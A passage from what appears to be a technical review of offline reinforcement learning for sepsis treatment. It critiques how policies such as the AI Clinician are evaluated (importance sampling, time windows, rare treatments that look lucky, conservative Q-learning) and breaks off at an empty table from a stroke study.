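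A bootstrap confidence bound does not protect against this. Bootstrapping repeatedly resamples the same patients and recalculates the score. If none of the patients with substantial weight died, hardly any resample will include a death that lowers the score much. The interval is then narrow and its lower bound high, so a rule that picks the highest lower bound favours these models. The developers acknowledged in their paper that both WIS and its bootstrap intervals can be biased.

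Testing the winning policy on eRI removes most of this luck, but not a systematic skew. If treatment matches the policy more often for mild patients than for severe ones in Boston, the same is probably true in other American hospitals.

The AI Clinician may disagree with clinicians in severe cases because its table overrates treatments that severe patients seldom received. WIS would then fail to reveal the error, because few of these patients received the treatments the AI Clinician recommends. This explanation is more mundane than the idea that the agent exploited its evaluation, and it fits the facts better, but it is still a conjecture.

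### How few patients can carry a score

Clinicians chose the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, so the records usually contain some examples of it. But WIS requires the clinician's treatment to match the recommendation in every window of a record, and the average record has about 14 windows.

Suppose a mildly ill patient spends 14 windows in states where clinicians follow the recommendation 90% of the time, typically by giving nothing. The chance that the patient's treatment matches the recommendation in all 14 windows is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. Treatment varies much more for severely ill patients, so suppose clinicians follow the recommendation 30% of the time, which is still six times the 5% mark. The chance of a complete match is then 0.3¹⁴, or about one in 21 million, so a hospital database is very unlikely to contain a severely ill patient whose treatment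 matched throughout.

WIS is *consistent*, meaning that its estimate approaches the truth as the data grow, if the behaviour policy is right and every recommended treatment has some chance of being given. A severe patient with a long stay who matched the recommendations would get a weight of about 21 million, against 4.4 for a matching mild patient, and would stand in for all the severe patients who did not match. But with a few thousand patients, or even 79,000, usually no such patient matches and the score describes only the rest, though occasionally one does and outweighs everybody else.

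The best measurements come from Gottesman and colleagues, who used 750 states and 25 treatments, as the AI Clinician did. For one policy, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients (about 0.6%) were usable. They also tried a policy that always chooses the treatment clinicians gave most often in that state, which is as close to ordinary practice as a fixed rule can get. Only 167 patients (4%) were usable for that policy, and their stays averaged six windows instead of 13. Neither policy would pass the 10% rule of thumb.

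The figure of 25 is a generous estimate of the effective sample size because it includes every patient with a non-zero weight. Kish's formula can give at most that number, and it gives less if the weights are uneven. The same share of the eRI patients would be about 500 people, but their effective sample size can still be close to one if a single long stay has a weight in the millions.

Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Faisal and Celi, co-wrote that study. They also co-wrote the 2019 guidelines, in which Gottesman and colleagues advise readers of any such study to ask how large the sample effectively was, and warn that the patients whose treatment matched the policy are a biased group as well as a small one. The reply to Jeter and colleagues cites the guidelines but doesn't give an effective sample size for the AI policy or describe the patients who contributed most to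 its score. It says only that there is "no indication" that the policy favours the least sick patients. Checking this would need no new data, only the patients' weights and SOFA scores.

The ranking in the 2018 tests also changed with the estimator. Gottesman and colleagues used a *doubly robust* method, which predicts each patient's outcome with a model and then uses the matching patients to correct the prediction. By this method, the learned policy seemed to do better than the physicians. When they used a weighted method with no model, the estimates varied more widely and the apparent advantage disappeared. The model had greatly overestimated the learned policy, valuing it at about 70 when saving every patient would have earned only about 50 at the usual length of stay and their discount of 0.95.

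The AI policy's score of 84.5 on eRI has a similar problem. The score probably rests on patients who were less ill, had shorter stays or were luckier than the rest, because otherwise the policy would prevent about nine deaths in ten, which is much harder to believe. The score does not show which of the three differences mattered most, so it does not confirm that avoiding the sickest patients was the main cause.

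Other evidence makes the first explanation even less plausible. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) tried to predict how the severity of sepsis changes over time, and found in preliminary results that information about clinicians' treatments did not significantly improve the predictions. The study suggests that clinicians may not vary their treatment enough for its effect to be measurable. If so, a strategy that prevents most deaths would be hard to learn from records of this kind. The developers' simulation does not support the high score either, because they ran it only under the clinicians' policy.

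### Checking one estimator against another

WIS is still in use. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used it to compare an AI policy with clinicians on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the Boston database. The reward combined a large final reward for survival with smaller ones for changes in the SOFA score. The smaller rewards don't give more weight to patients whose treatment differed from the AI policy's, because the weights depend only on treatments and states. The researchers drew 10,000 bootstrap samples to get a confidence interval, but patients with almost no weight still have almost no effect on the estimate when they are resampled.

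Many researchers now add *fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE), which fits a model of the future reward that a given policy would earn from each state. FQE avoids the problem of long stays because it uses data from all patients, including those whose treatment does not match the policy in every window. But in states where clinicians never tried a treatment, the model's estimate for that treatment is a guess.

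In the version of the example where clinicians treated all 40 severe patients, 24 of them lived. Among mild patients, survival was 96% without treatment and 90% with it. A simple model that assumes treatment has the same effect on everyone would estimate that leaving patients untreated adds six percentage points to survival. It would therefore predict 66% survival for untreated severe patients, and 84% for the never-treat policy overall. That is less absurd than the 96% from WIS, but still above the clinicians' 81%. Both methods wrongly rank never treating above the clinicians' policy, so their agreement would not be good evidence that the ranking is right.

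Disagreement is more informative, because at least one of the estimates must then be wrong. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* applied both WIS and FQE to vasopressor policies from three training methods, one of which simply imitates clinicians. The results varied substantially and the confidence intervals overlapped, so no policy could be shown to be better than the others. Yet all three policies were clinically plausible, giving more vasopressor when blood pressure was low and less when it was high. Jeter and colleagues said their rebuilt agent had failed to learn this relationship, but these policies show that offline training does not always lead to that failure.

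*Position* (2024), a paper calling for a reassessment of the field, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis data set. The ranking of the learning algorithms changed significantly with the evaluation metric and the definitions of the states, actions and rewards. With some of these choices, random baselines scored higher than the trained policies, so the zero-drug result was not peculiar to the AI Clinician's code.

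*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) publishes the kinds of figures that were missing from the 2019 exchange. It uses FQE and a doubly robust estimator, and reports the patients' weights and the effective sample size for each policy in its internal tests. It also reports how often ratios were *clipped*, meaning capped so that one patient cannot dominate the estimate. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but biases it, because it takes weight away from the rare patients who represent many others.

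For the clinicians' own policy, the effective sample size in that study is 500, the full test set. The paper notes that this is true by construction and does not show that its model of the clinicians' behaviour is right. Errors in that model matter for every other policy, because its estimate of the clinicians' behaviour is the denominator of every weight. If the model overstates how often clinicians withhold vasopressors from very sick patients, the few who went without will get too little weight, and a policy of withholding will look safer than it is. The study's confidence intervals don't account for this error, because they were computed by resampling only the patients, with all the fitted models held fixed.

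## Treatments matched to the wrong moment in the record

Training and evaluation assume that a state describes the patient just before the clinician chose the treatment. Cutting records into four-hour windows easily breaks this assumption, because the state summarises a whole window and a treatment that began halfway through it has already changed some of the measurements.

### A vasopressor inside one window

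A hypothetical patient's blood pressure, recorded every half hour from 8:00, is 72, 66, 54, 50, 68, 74, 76 and 76. A nurse starts a vasopressor just after the 9:30 reading of 50, and the pressure recovers by 10:00. The average for the window is 67, above the recommended target of 65. The summary therefore shows a patient with acceptable blood pressure who received a vasopressor.

Jeter and colleagues described this sequence in their 2019 critique of the AI Clinician. They point out that vasopressors work almost instantly, so a collapse, its treatment and the recovery can all fit into a single four-hour window. An agent could learn from such windows that patients with normal blood pressure should get vasopressors. They did not count how often this happens.

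The opposite lesson is also possible. Suppose that blood pressure collapses in 120 equally ill patients. Doctors give 100 of them a vasopressor, and 78 live. The other 20 get none, and 10 live. A further 200 patients stay stable without the drug, and 190 of them live. Among patients who collapse, the drug raises survival from 50% to 78%. But an agent that sees only the average pressure of the treatment window might get this picture:

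| Average pressure in the window | Survival with a vasopressor | Survival without |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72 of 80 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Low | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

The drug works but looks harmful in both rows, so an agent would learn to withhold it. In the top row, the treated patients collapsed and recovered, while the untreated ones never collapsed. In the bottom row, the treated patients are the ones in whom the drug failed.

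The mismatch also causes problems when the agent is used on the ward. At noon, the agent receives the summary for 8:00 to 12:00 and has to recommend a dose for the next four hours. But it learned to match each summary with the dose given during the period the summary covers.

### Moving the treatment by one window

*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines this misalignment in sepsis programs. The error is easy to miss because researchers usually prepare test and training data with the same code, so both are misaligned in the same way and the policy can still score well. Shifting the action index by one step fixes the error by pairing each window's treatment with the summary of the previous window. The AI Clinician's developers had tried something similar by moving slow laboratory results four hours later, but that check did not address blood pressure, which reacts to a vasopressor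 much faster.

The shift keeps the treatment's effect out of the state, but it can also leave out the reason for the treatment. If all 320 invented patients were stable between 4:00 and 8:00, they look alike in that window's summary. Of the 100 who then received a vasopressor, 78% lived, compared with 91% of the 220 who did not. The drug still looks harmful because the collapse that prompted it came after the window ended. This is confounding by indication again, here created by dividing the record into windows, since the original record includes the collapse. If the collapse had begun at 7:00 and the treatment at 8:10, the shifted data would have had them in the right order.

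Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, had already described windowing as a form of confounding. They simulated a spring with random disturbances and an action with a known effect. In some runs the action was more likely after low readings, and in others its probability did not depend on the readings. They then averaged the readings over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps and estimated the action's effect from the averages.

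When the action did not depend on the readings, every window size gave roughly the right answer. When it depended strongly on them, the two widest windows gave part of the effect the wrong sign, so the action seemed to push the spring in the opposite direction. Recording treatment times more precisely would not have helped, because Schulam and Saria had kept the exact time of every action and averaged only the readings. A model that used the original reading times recovered the true effect. Schulam and Saria also gave the models every other property of the system, which no one could do for a patient.

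When clinicians make decisions at a regular hour, researchers can set the boundary between time windows just before it. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this for drugs that remove excess fluid in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. Most of their windows run from 6 a.m. to 6 a.m., because most ward rounds start soon afterwards, and they match each day's treatment to the patient's state in the previous window. This should work well for decisions made on the morning round, though it would still miss a sudden deterioration in the afternoon. In septic shock, staff adjust vasopressors at any hour, so no boundary would suit most decisions.

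### How often windows reverse cause and effect

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often the reason for a treatment gets lost in this way. They studied 12,238 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV who were on continuous insulin, which lowers blood glucose. Staff raised the insulin rate after a high glucose reading in 39,342 cases, and lowered or stopped it after a low one in 2,049. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and 8 minutes after a low one.

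The team used the recommended alignment, taking each state from the window before the treatment. But with one-hour windows, a glucose reading and the insulin change it prompted fell into the same window in more than 70% of cases, so the reading appeared to be a result of the change. The share was even higher with wider windows. Averaging within windows also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and often merged several insulin decisions into one.

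A simple calculation gives similar figures: if window boundaries fall at random, two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of sharing a one-hour window and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour one. They are more likely to fall in separate windows than in the same one only if the windows are shorter than 28 minutes. These figures are for insulin, but staff are unlikely to respond more slowly to a collapsing blood pressure.

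### What the windows cost in simulation

Real records cannot show how a policy would have performed, so Frost and colleagues used two simulated environments. One was LavaGap, a grid in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The other was the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which American regulators accept as a substitute for some animal studies. Of its 30 virtual patients, the team used 18 for training, six to decide when to stop, and six for the final test.

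In both modified environments, the agent could not choose when to act. In LavaGap, each decision lasted a random one to three steps. In the diabetes simulator, each insulin rate stayed in force for between 10 minutes and two hours. A partly trained agent acted as the clinician and produced ten million steps of diabetes records.

Frost and colleagues made several versions of these records. One kept the original timing of decisions. Another, the *interpolated* version, treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, even when the insulin rate had not changed. The rest used two-hour or four-hour windows and took each state from the window before the treatment. The team trained three algorithms on each version. *Behavioural cloning* copies the doses in the data without using rewards. *Implicit Q-learning* and *conservative Q-learning* search for better doses but stay close to those in the data.

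With the original timing, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. They did worse on interpolated records, worse again with two-hour windows, and worst with four-hour windows. Every agent trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and some scored 60% lower than agents trained on the original timing. Among agents trained on altered records, only those using implicit Q-learning on the interpolated version beat the clinician, and only modestly. Results in LavaGap were very similar.

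The paper proposes three overlapping explanations:

- Windows create sequences that never happened, such as a glucose spike that seems to follow the insulin increase it actually prompted. The agent then learns harmful doses that look good in the altered data.
- Records with evenly spaced decisions teach the agent to expect frequent chances to correct a dose. If the next chance comes two hours later instead of ten minutes later, a strong dose meant for a short time can do harm.
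- Errors compound when one decision becomes many. A two-hour infusion turns into twelve ten-minute decisions, and each mistake can take the patient into a state that the agent has never seen.

The authors guess that the last explanation is why interpolated records did poorly even when the agent could act every ten minutes. The experiment did not separate the three effects, so we can't tell how much of the 60% came from each. But it does show that the one-step shift was not enough here, because the windowed records already had it.

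The most worrying result came from behavioural cloning, which drove glucose to a dangerous extreme in nearly every episode when trained on windowed records. This algorithm never uses the reward, so a better reward could not have prevented the failure.

### Why the usual evaluation misses it

The team also asked whether researchers with only the records would have noticed the problem. They ran fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) on the records and compared its predictions with the agents' performance in the simulator. The predictions were reasonably accurate with the original timing and with interpolated records. For agents trained on windows, FQE predicted scores 1.5 to 3 times the simulated clinician's, but in the simulator those agents matched the clinician or did worse.

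FQE failed because its own data contained the same invented sequences. If an increase in insulin seems to help in the windowed training records, it seems to help in the windowed test records too. FQE used patients who were not in the agents' training data, but testing on new patients does not protect against this problem. A second hospital's records would have the same flaw if researchers cut them into windows in the same way.

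This is one of the few cases in which anyone has measured the gap between a policy's evaluation score and its actual performance. The agents scored highly because the records and the evaluation contained the same error. A badly chosen reward was not the cause, since agents trained on the original timing did well with the same reward.

The results may not fully apply to sepsis, so the size of the loss there is unknown. The simulated patients have only a few measurements, and the loss from averaging may be larger for them than for a patient with dozens. The simulated clinician also made decisions at random times, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. Finally, all three algorithms learn directly from the records, while the AI Clinician first built a model of how patients change, in the form of a transition table.

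Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 and found that 43 had resampled their data into regular time windows. Forty-five of the 50 were evaluated only on past records, which would probably miss this problem. Only one study, on the blood thinner warfarin, explicitly modelled the irregular times between decisions.

Frost and colleagues recommend doing the same elsewhere. Their method adds up the rewards between one decision and the next and discounts the value of the next state according to the time that has passed. With a discount factor of 0.99 per ten-minute step, holding a dose for an hour multiplies that value by 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. Training therefore accounts for how long each decision lasted, and the agent still receives the readings in the right order.

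### Whether shorter steps are enough

Most sepsis researchers would find shorter time windows easier to adopt than a different learning framework. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III, pairing each state with the treatment from the next window. They scored every policy on records divided into windows of each length, so that they could compare policies trained with different windows on the same test.

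The table shows weighted importance sampling (WIS) scores for one of their two training setups, in which the model of clinicians' behaviour was fixed in advance. Each score is the estimated survival in per cent, with the effective sample size in brackets. The clinicians' score is 94.1.

| Window used in training | Score on one-hour records | Score on four-hour records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 94.9 (163) |
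| 2 hours | 96.3 (47) | 94.9 (163) |
| 4 hours | 97.6 (26) | 94.9 (162) |
| 8 hours | 93.3 (50) | 94.4 (144) |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall in this setup, but the evidence for better performance is weak. On four-hour records, the scores are almost the same and their confidence intervals overlap heavily. On one-hour records, the four-hour policy scored highest, but with an effective sample size of only 26 patients. The ranking changed in the other setup, where a neural network learned the clinicians' behaviour during training. One eight-hour policy there scored 96.9 with an effective sample size of about two.

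Testing on four-hour records also removes most of the advantage of a short window, because a one-hour policy can choose only once every four hours and the test repeats that choice for the rest of the window. But testing on one-hour records shrinks the effective sample size, because a patient's treatment has to match the policy at more points. For the one-hour policy, it falls from 341 on eight-hour records to 163 on four-hour records and 48 on one-hour records.

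All these scores come from windowed data. Frost and colleagues showed only that FQE fails on such data, but WIS uses the same summaries and could miss the same errors. The similar scores are therefore weak evidence that window size makes little difference to patients. If staff respond to blood pressure as fast as they do to glucose, most treatment triggers would occur after the period the state covers, even with one-hour windows.

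### Dense rewards depend on the order of events

Jeter and colleagues also criticised the AI Clinician for having no short-term reward, such as one for keeping blood pressure normal. They argue that this stopped it from learning how vasopressors relate to blood pressure. But in windows like the ones they describe, a policy trained with a blood-pressure reward could learn the wrong relationship.

Suppose the reward is the change in average blood pressure from one window to the next. The invented patient averaged 74 between 4:00 and 8:00, then 67 in the window with the collapse. With the recommended alignment, the vasopressor receives a reward of −7 because of the collapse that made it necessary, even though the pressure rose from 50 to 76 after the nurse started the drug.

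An action can also earn credit for an effect it did not cause. In another patient, fluid given before 8:00 lifts the average pressure from 56 to 70, and at 11:30 a doctor adds a low dose of vasopressor as a precaution. The vasopressor earns +14 for a rise that ended before the drug was given. An agent trained on many such windows would learn when doctors tend to start the drug and treat that pattern as the drug's effect.

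*A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a sepsis program that acts every four hours. Its rewards are based on changes in the SOFA score, with a final reward for 90-day survival. A SOFA score can also worsen early in a window, before the treatment that responds to it. The final reward is safer here, because survival to day 90 comes after every treatment in the record. But it doesn't correct the states, so a survival reward can still produce the misleading table of the 320 patients.

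The diabetes experiment already used the kind of dense reward that Singh and colleagues recommend. Every ten minutes, the agent earned points according to the patient's glucose, which insulin acts on, and it lost 10,000 points if glucose reached a fatal extreme. In the windowed records, Frost and colleagues added up these points over the whole window, including any minutes before the insulin changed. The high glucose that prompted a new dose could therefore count against that dose. With the original timing, the same reward produced agents that beat the simulated clinician.

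## Rare treatments that appear always to work

Even with events in the right order, a program can overvalue a rarely used treatment by chance. Suppose that in one state, clinicians gave treatment A to 300 patients, of whom 240 survived, and treatment B to three patients, who all survived. If survival scores +100 and death scores −100, A has a value of 60 and B has a value of 100, so the program recommends B. But if B saves only 60% of patients, there is a 22% chance that all three would survive.

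### Why the highest estimate is often a small sample

A lucky record on one treatment would do little harm, but clinicians use many treatments only rarely. Suppose that each of 750 states has one treatment like A, which saves 80% of patients, and five like B, which each save 60%. Each of the five has been tried on three patients. The chance that at least one of them has a perfect record is 70%, so the program would choose a treatment like B in about 530 of the 750 states. It would predict 94% survival overall, but only 66% of patients would live, compared with 80% if it always chose A.

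Each estimate is unbiased on its own. An estimate based on three patients is typically too high or too low by about 28 percentage points, and one based on 300 patients by about two. The program introduces bias by selecting the highest estimate, because the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

The backward calculation then passes the error to earlier decisions. Suppose treatment C leads to the state where B looks like a certain cure, and treatment D leads to a state where patients really have an 85% chance. The program ranks C higher. Thousands more records of C would not correct this, because the error is in the estimated value of B. In a stay of 14 windows, the program can make such a choice 14 times.

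### Guaranteed cures in a simulator

*Sepsis World Model* (Kiani, Wang and Xu, 2019) describes GYMIC, a sepsis simulator in which an agent can try treatments freely. It uses neural networks trained on MIMIC records to predict a patient's next state, whether the stay ends, and whether the patient survives. The simulator is limited to what can be learned from those records, even though free experimentation seems to remove the main handicap of offline learning.

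When Kiani and colleagues rewarded an agent for survival alone, it settled on more or less one treatment and the simulated stays became very short. When they added a penalty for strong doses, the agent chose milder treatment, but its choices became even less varied in one version of the simulator. The researchers suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a few interventions that had gone well.

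Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021) state more definitely, in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, that some treatments occurred only a few times in GYMIC's training data, always with a good outcome, and became "silver bullets" in the simulator. This explanation is plausible, but neither paper identifies the treatments or counts how often they occurred. The short stays may also have another cause, since Kiani and colleagues thought the network that ends a stay was probably overfitted too.

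Choudhary and colleagues provide better evidence. They built a second version of their ICU-Sepsis test bed that permitted a treatment in a state after about five appearances there, the AI Clinician's threshold, instead of 20. The best policy then saved 96% of simulated patients, compared with 88% at the higher threshold and 77% in the records. They suspect that the policy exploited rare treatments that had gone well by chance. To check, they removed permitted treatments at random and ran the policies again, 32 times for each setting. Results varied more with the low threshold, as one would expect if the high survival depended on a few such treatments.

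A rough calculation shows why the threshold matters so much. In a state where one window in ten ends in death whatever the treatment, a treatment that appears five times has a 59% chance of showing no deaths, and one that appears 20 times has a 12% chance. If the state has five such treatments, the chance that at least one shows no deaths is 99% when each appears five times and 48% when each appears 20 times. Raising the threshold to 20 therefore helps a lot, but some of the 88% could still be luck.

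In the version with the low threshold, stays under the best policy averaged 24.8 windows, compared with 13.3 in the records, probably for the same reason. A treatment with no recorded deaths can only move a simulated patient to recovery or to another living state, so an agent can keep using such treatments until the patient recovers. The AI Clinician's table differed from this one, but some of its recommendations were probably also partly due to chance.

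Agents in ICU-Sepsis gain nothing from choosing a treatment too rare to meet the threshold, because the simulator replaces it with a random permitted one. GYMIC's network predicts a next state for any treatment, however few records support it. Researchers still train agents in learned simulators. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) describes a simulator built from 20,092 stays in MIMIC-IV. A language-model agent uses this simulator both in training and when choosing treatments.

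### "Superhuman" in which environment?

*Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) reports that its agent raised the recovery rate by more than 3% compared with clinicians. The patients were simulated. The team built one simulator from 80% of the records and another from the remaining 20%. They trained the agent in the first and tested it in both, on 10,000 simulated patients each. The "clinician" was a policy that chose each treatment as often as real clinicians had for patients in the same state.

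| Survival measured at | Simulator | Clinicians' policy | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Training | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| 90 days | Test | 85.4% | 88.8% |
| 28 days | Training | 89.6% | 99.95% |
| 28 days | Test | 89.6% | 87.1% |

Almost every patient in the training simulator survived under the agent's policy. In the test simulator, 90-day survival was 3.4 points higher under the agent's policy than under the clinicians' policy, but 28-day survival was 2.5 points lower. The abstract mentions only the 90-day result. When the team repeated the procedure with ten random splits of the data, survival under the agent's policy in the test simulators fell to about the clinicians' level.

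Böck and colleagues found that a good treatment in one simulator could be a bad one in the other, and they expect this gap to shrink with more data. The agent's original policy also sent some simulated patients into loops, so their stays never ended. The team therefore tested a diluted policy that chose the best treatment half the time, the second best a quarter of the time, and so on.

A separate test simulator is a safeguard because a run of good outcomes that occurs by chance in one set of records is unlikely to recur in another. But this simulator was built from only a fifth of the data, so its probabilities are noisy, and simulating 10,000 patients doesn't make them more accurate. The results give little reason to think that the agent is better than clinicians.

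### Ruling out or penalising thin evidence

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* describes a trade-off between imitating clinicians and maximising value. A policy that imitates clinicians stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes. Maximising value takes outcomes into account, but the policy then drifts towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records. Most remedies are a compromise between the two.

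The AI Clinician's cut-off, a minimum count, is the simplest. It would remove treatment B, which only three patients received, but not a treatment given to five patients who all happened to do well.

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) filters treatments by share instead of count. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) describes its purpose as preventing the program from assigning values to treatments that do not appear in the data. In the version for a fixed list of treatments, the program first learns to predict how likely clinicians are to choose each treatment in each state. It then drops every treatment whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely treatment's, and picks the one with the highest Q-value from the rest. If the fraction is 30% and the most likely treatment has a probability of 50%, the program drops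 any treatment with a probability below 15%. It applies the same filter in the backward calculation, so a rare treatment whose good results came by chance can't inflate earlier values either.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) keeps every treatment on the list but lowers the values of those with little support. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, give the quantity that training minimises. Leaving out a technical term, it is

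α × (average Q-value of the treatments the agent favours − average Q-value of the treatments clinicians gave) + ½ × (average squared error of the Q-values)

The first part lowers the values of treatments that the agent favours and raises the values of those that clinicians gave. These effects cancel for a treatment that both choose equally often. The number α sets the strength of this penalty. The second part fits the Q-values to the records, as in ordinary Q-learning.

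Suppose α is 1 and the agent is equally likely to choose A or B. B makes up half of the agent's choices but only 1% of the clinicians', so its value falls from 100 to about 50. A's value rises from 60 to 60.5, and the agent now prefers A. With α at 0.5, B's value would fall only to about 75, and the agent would still prefer B.

BCQ and CQL both restrict a treatment based on how common it is relative to others, rather than how much evidence there is about it. If clinicians had given B to 3,000 patients and A to 300,000, CQL would penalise B exactly as much as before and BCQ would still exclude it, even though 3,000 patients would be ample evidence of how well B works.

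A confidence bound accounts for the amount of evidence. With 95% confidence, B's three survivors out of three show only that survival is above about 37%, while A's 240 out of 300 show that it is above about 76%. A program that compared these lower bounds would choose A. But the result depends on how the bounds are calculated. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, estimated the uncertainty of each Q-value by resampling patients 100 times. This has the same weakness as the AI Clinician's bootstrap bounds, since resampling B's three survivors never produces a death. The researchers acknowledge that resampling cannot detect coincidences in the training data. Their program usefully flags treatments that never occur in a state, but it would not flag one with three survivors. The program rejected 69.9% of the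 clinicians' actual treatments as inferior with 99% confidence, which seems far too sure given how little is known about sepsis treatment.

### When caution favours mild treatment

Methods that stay close to common practice will also reproduce its patterns. Nambiar and colleagues studied this in 71,863 patients with type 2 diabetes in Singapore, whose doctors left treatment unchanged at 64% of visits. When blood sugar was above target, doctors left treatment unchanged at 51% of visits and intensified it at 40.3%. CQL recommended intensifying treatment at 37.8% of these above-target visits with α at 1, and at 57.5% with α at 0.1. Ordinary Q-learning, which lacks CQL's protection, recommended it at 97.5% of them but agreed with doctors at only 1.5% of all visits.

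In the team's sepsis data, the most common treatment was the lowest dose level of both fluid and vasopressor, which was given in 27.1% of windows. Nambiar and colleagues warn that offline methods may therefore recommend too little treatment. The diabetes figures support the general concern, but in sepsis nobody knows how much treatment is enough. If the program kept a separate value for each state, mild treatment would gain an advantage only in states where clinicians often choose it, mainly those of less ill patients. A neural network shares what it learns across states, so a preference for mild doses could spread to sicker patients.

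*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) describes a more extreme outcome, in which a cautious method ends up copying clinicians. On MIMIC-III sepsis data, implicit Q-learning chose the same treatment as clinicians 69% of the time, and its value estimates were slightly lower for its own choices than for theirs.

To counter the imbalance, Nambiar and colleagues resampled the records so that rare treatments appeared more often in training and common ones less often. On the sepsis data, CQL then recommended high doses more often. With the most aggressive resampling, CQL's agreement with clinicians fell from 30.1% to 25.3%, and its weighted importance sampling (WIS) score rose from 0.175 to 0.210, on a scale from −1 to 1. WIS scores varied by about as much between runs with different random splits of the data, so the increase is weak evidence of an improvement.

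Resampling also weakens the protection against luck. That version raised the share of the rarest sepsis treatment about 24-fold. If each of B's three survivors appeared 24 times in the records, B would seem to have 72 patients, and CQL with α at 1 would value it at about 98 instead of 50. The agent would choose B again, even though the copies add no information about it. Resampling is safer for uncommon treatments that still have hundreds of patients, which are also the ones CQL penalises too heavily.

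### How much the records show about treatment

All these methods assume that the records show which of the common treatments work better. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* gives reason to doubt this, because it found that treatment information was of little use for predicting the course of sepsis. The researchers trained 81 models on hourly data from 33,779 patients to predict changes in three measures of severity, including the SOFA score, 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Models that received the treatments given in those hours had almost the same errors as models that did not. Replacing the real doses with zeros or randomly shuffled doses also made little difference.

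Clinicians varied their treatment of patients in the same state, so uniform treatment does not explain why the treatment added no information. When the team tried to predict doses from patients' states, the predictions were poor, especially for fluids. Yet the variation had no measurable effect on severity. The researchers suggest that a range of doses may work about equally well, and that outcomes may depend more on chance or on unrecorded factors. They also allow that their models may not have made good use of the treatment data, or that filling in missing values may have made patients look more alike than they were.

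Confounding by indication could also hide a drug's benefit, if the patients who get the drug are sicker in ways that weren't recorded and their extra illness offsets it.

A treatment can have an important benefit even if knowing who received it barely improves prediction. Suppose half the patients receive a drug that raises survival from 75% to 80%. Knowing who received it would reduce the typical error in predicting survival by only about 0.2%, and a comparable effect on severity would be just as easy to miss. The study shows that any effect of treatment is hard to find in these records, but treatment could still make a difference.

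When the real differences between treatments are small, the differences between their estimates are mostly noise, so a program that picks the highest estimate chooses largely by luck. Even a randomised trial would need about 1,100 patients on each treatment to reliably detect a difference between 75% and 80% survival, far more than the 10 or 11 windows behind an average entry in the AI Clinician's table.

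No choice of reward can reveal a treatment effect that the records do not contain. If they contain a small effect, a dense reward might make it detectable with fewer patients, because organ function responds to a dose sooner than survival does. But many dense rewards use the SOFA score, which is one of the measures that could be predicted in the study almost as well without treatment data as with it.

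## A stroke registry whose reward recorded how ill patients already were

The most direct measurements of how prognosis can distort a reward come from stroke care, not from sepsis or intensive care. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), Kihun Rhee trained treatment policies on the records of 44,894 patients from 20 Korean hospitals, and the policies seemed to do slightly better than the doctors. Most of the gain disappeared when Rhee subtracted each patient's model-predicted outcome from their reward. Rhee calls this *reward-embedded confounding*: the reward reflects how ill patients already were as well as what the treatment did.

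No sepsis study seems to have measured this. But Rhee's explanation of the numbers has a gap, because the subtraction should not have changed the comparison.

### Two decisions and a disability score

All the patients had suffered an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. Doctors prescribe drugs to prevent further clots, often with a statin to lower cholesterol. Rhee sorted the prescriptions into six strategies. The most common was a pair of antiplatelet drugs, which 59% of patients received, and the rarest was a single antiplatelet drug (1.7%). Each record has two decision points, one in the acute phase and one at discharge.

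The reward depends mainly on the patient's score three months after the stroke on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The usual version is minus one-sixth of the score, with a further 0.3 subtracted for death and 0.1 added for a score of 0 or 1. A score of 3 therefore gives a reward of −0.5, and death gives −1.3. A small earlier reward is based on the change in stroke severity over the first 24 hours, but about 80% of the records lack that measurement and get zero for this part.

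Rhee tested five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, though not in every combination. None of the five families beat the doctors in a first comparison that used the same reward for all of them. The main comparison, of six rewards, used only conservative Q-learning (CQL).

To remove the effect of prognosis from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's three-month score from 743 features, excluding the drugs prescribed. The model explained 70% of the variation in scores. The *residualised* reward is minus one-sixth of the difference between the actual and predicted scores. For a patient who ends at 3, the reward is +0.17 if the predicted score was 4 and −0.33 if it was 1. The usual reward would be −0.5 in both cases.

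| Reward | Patients | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
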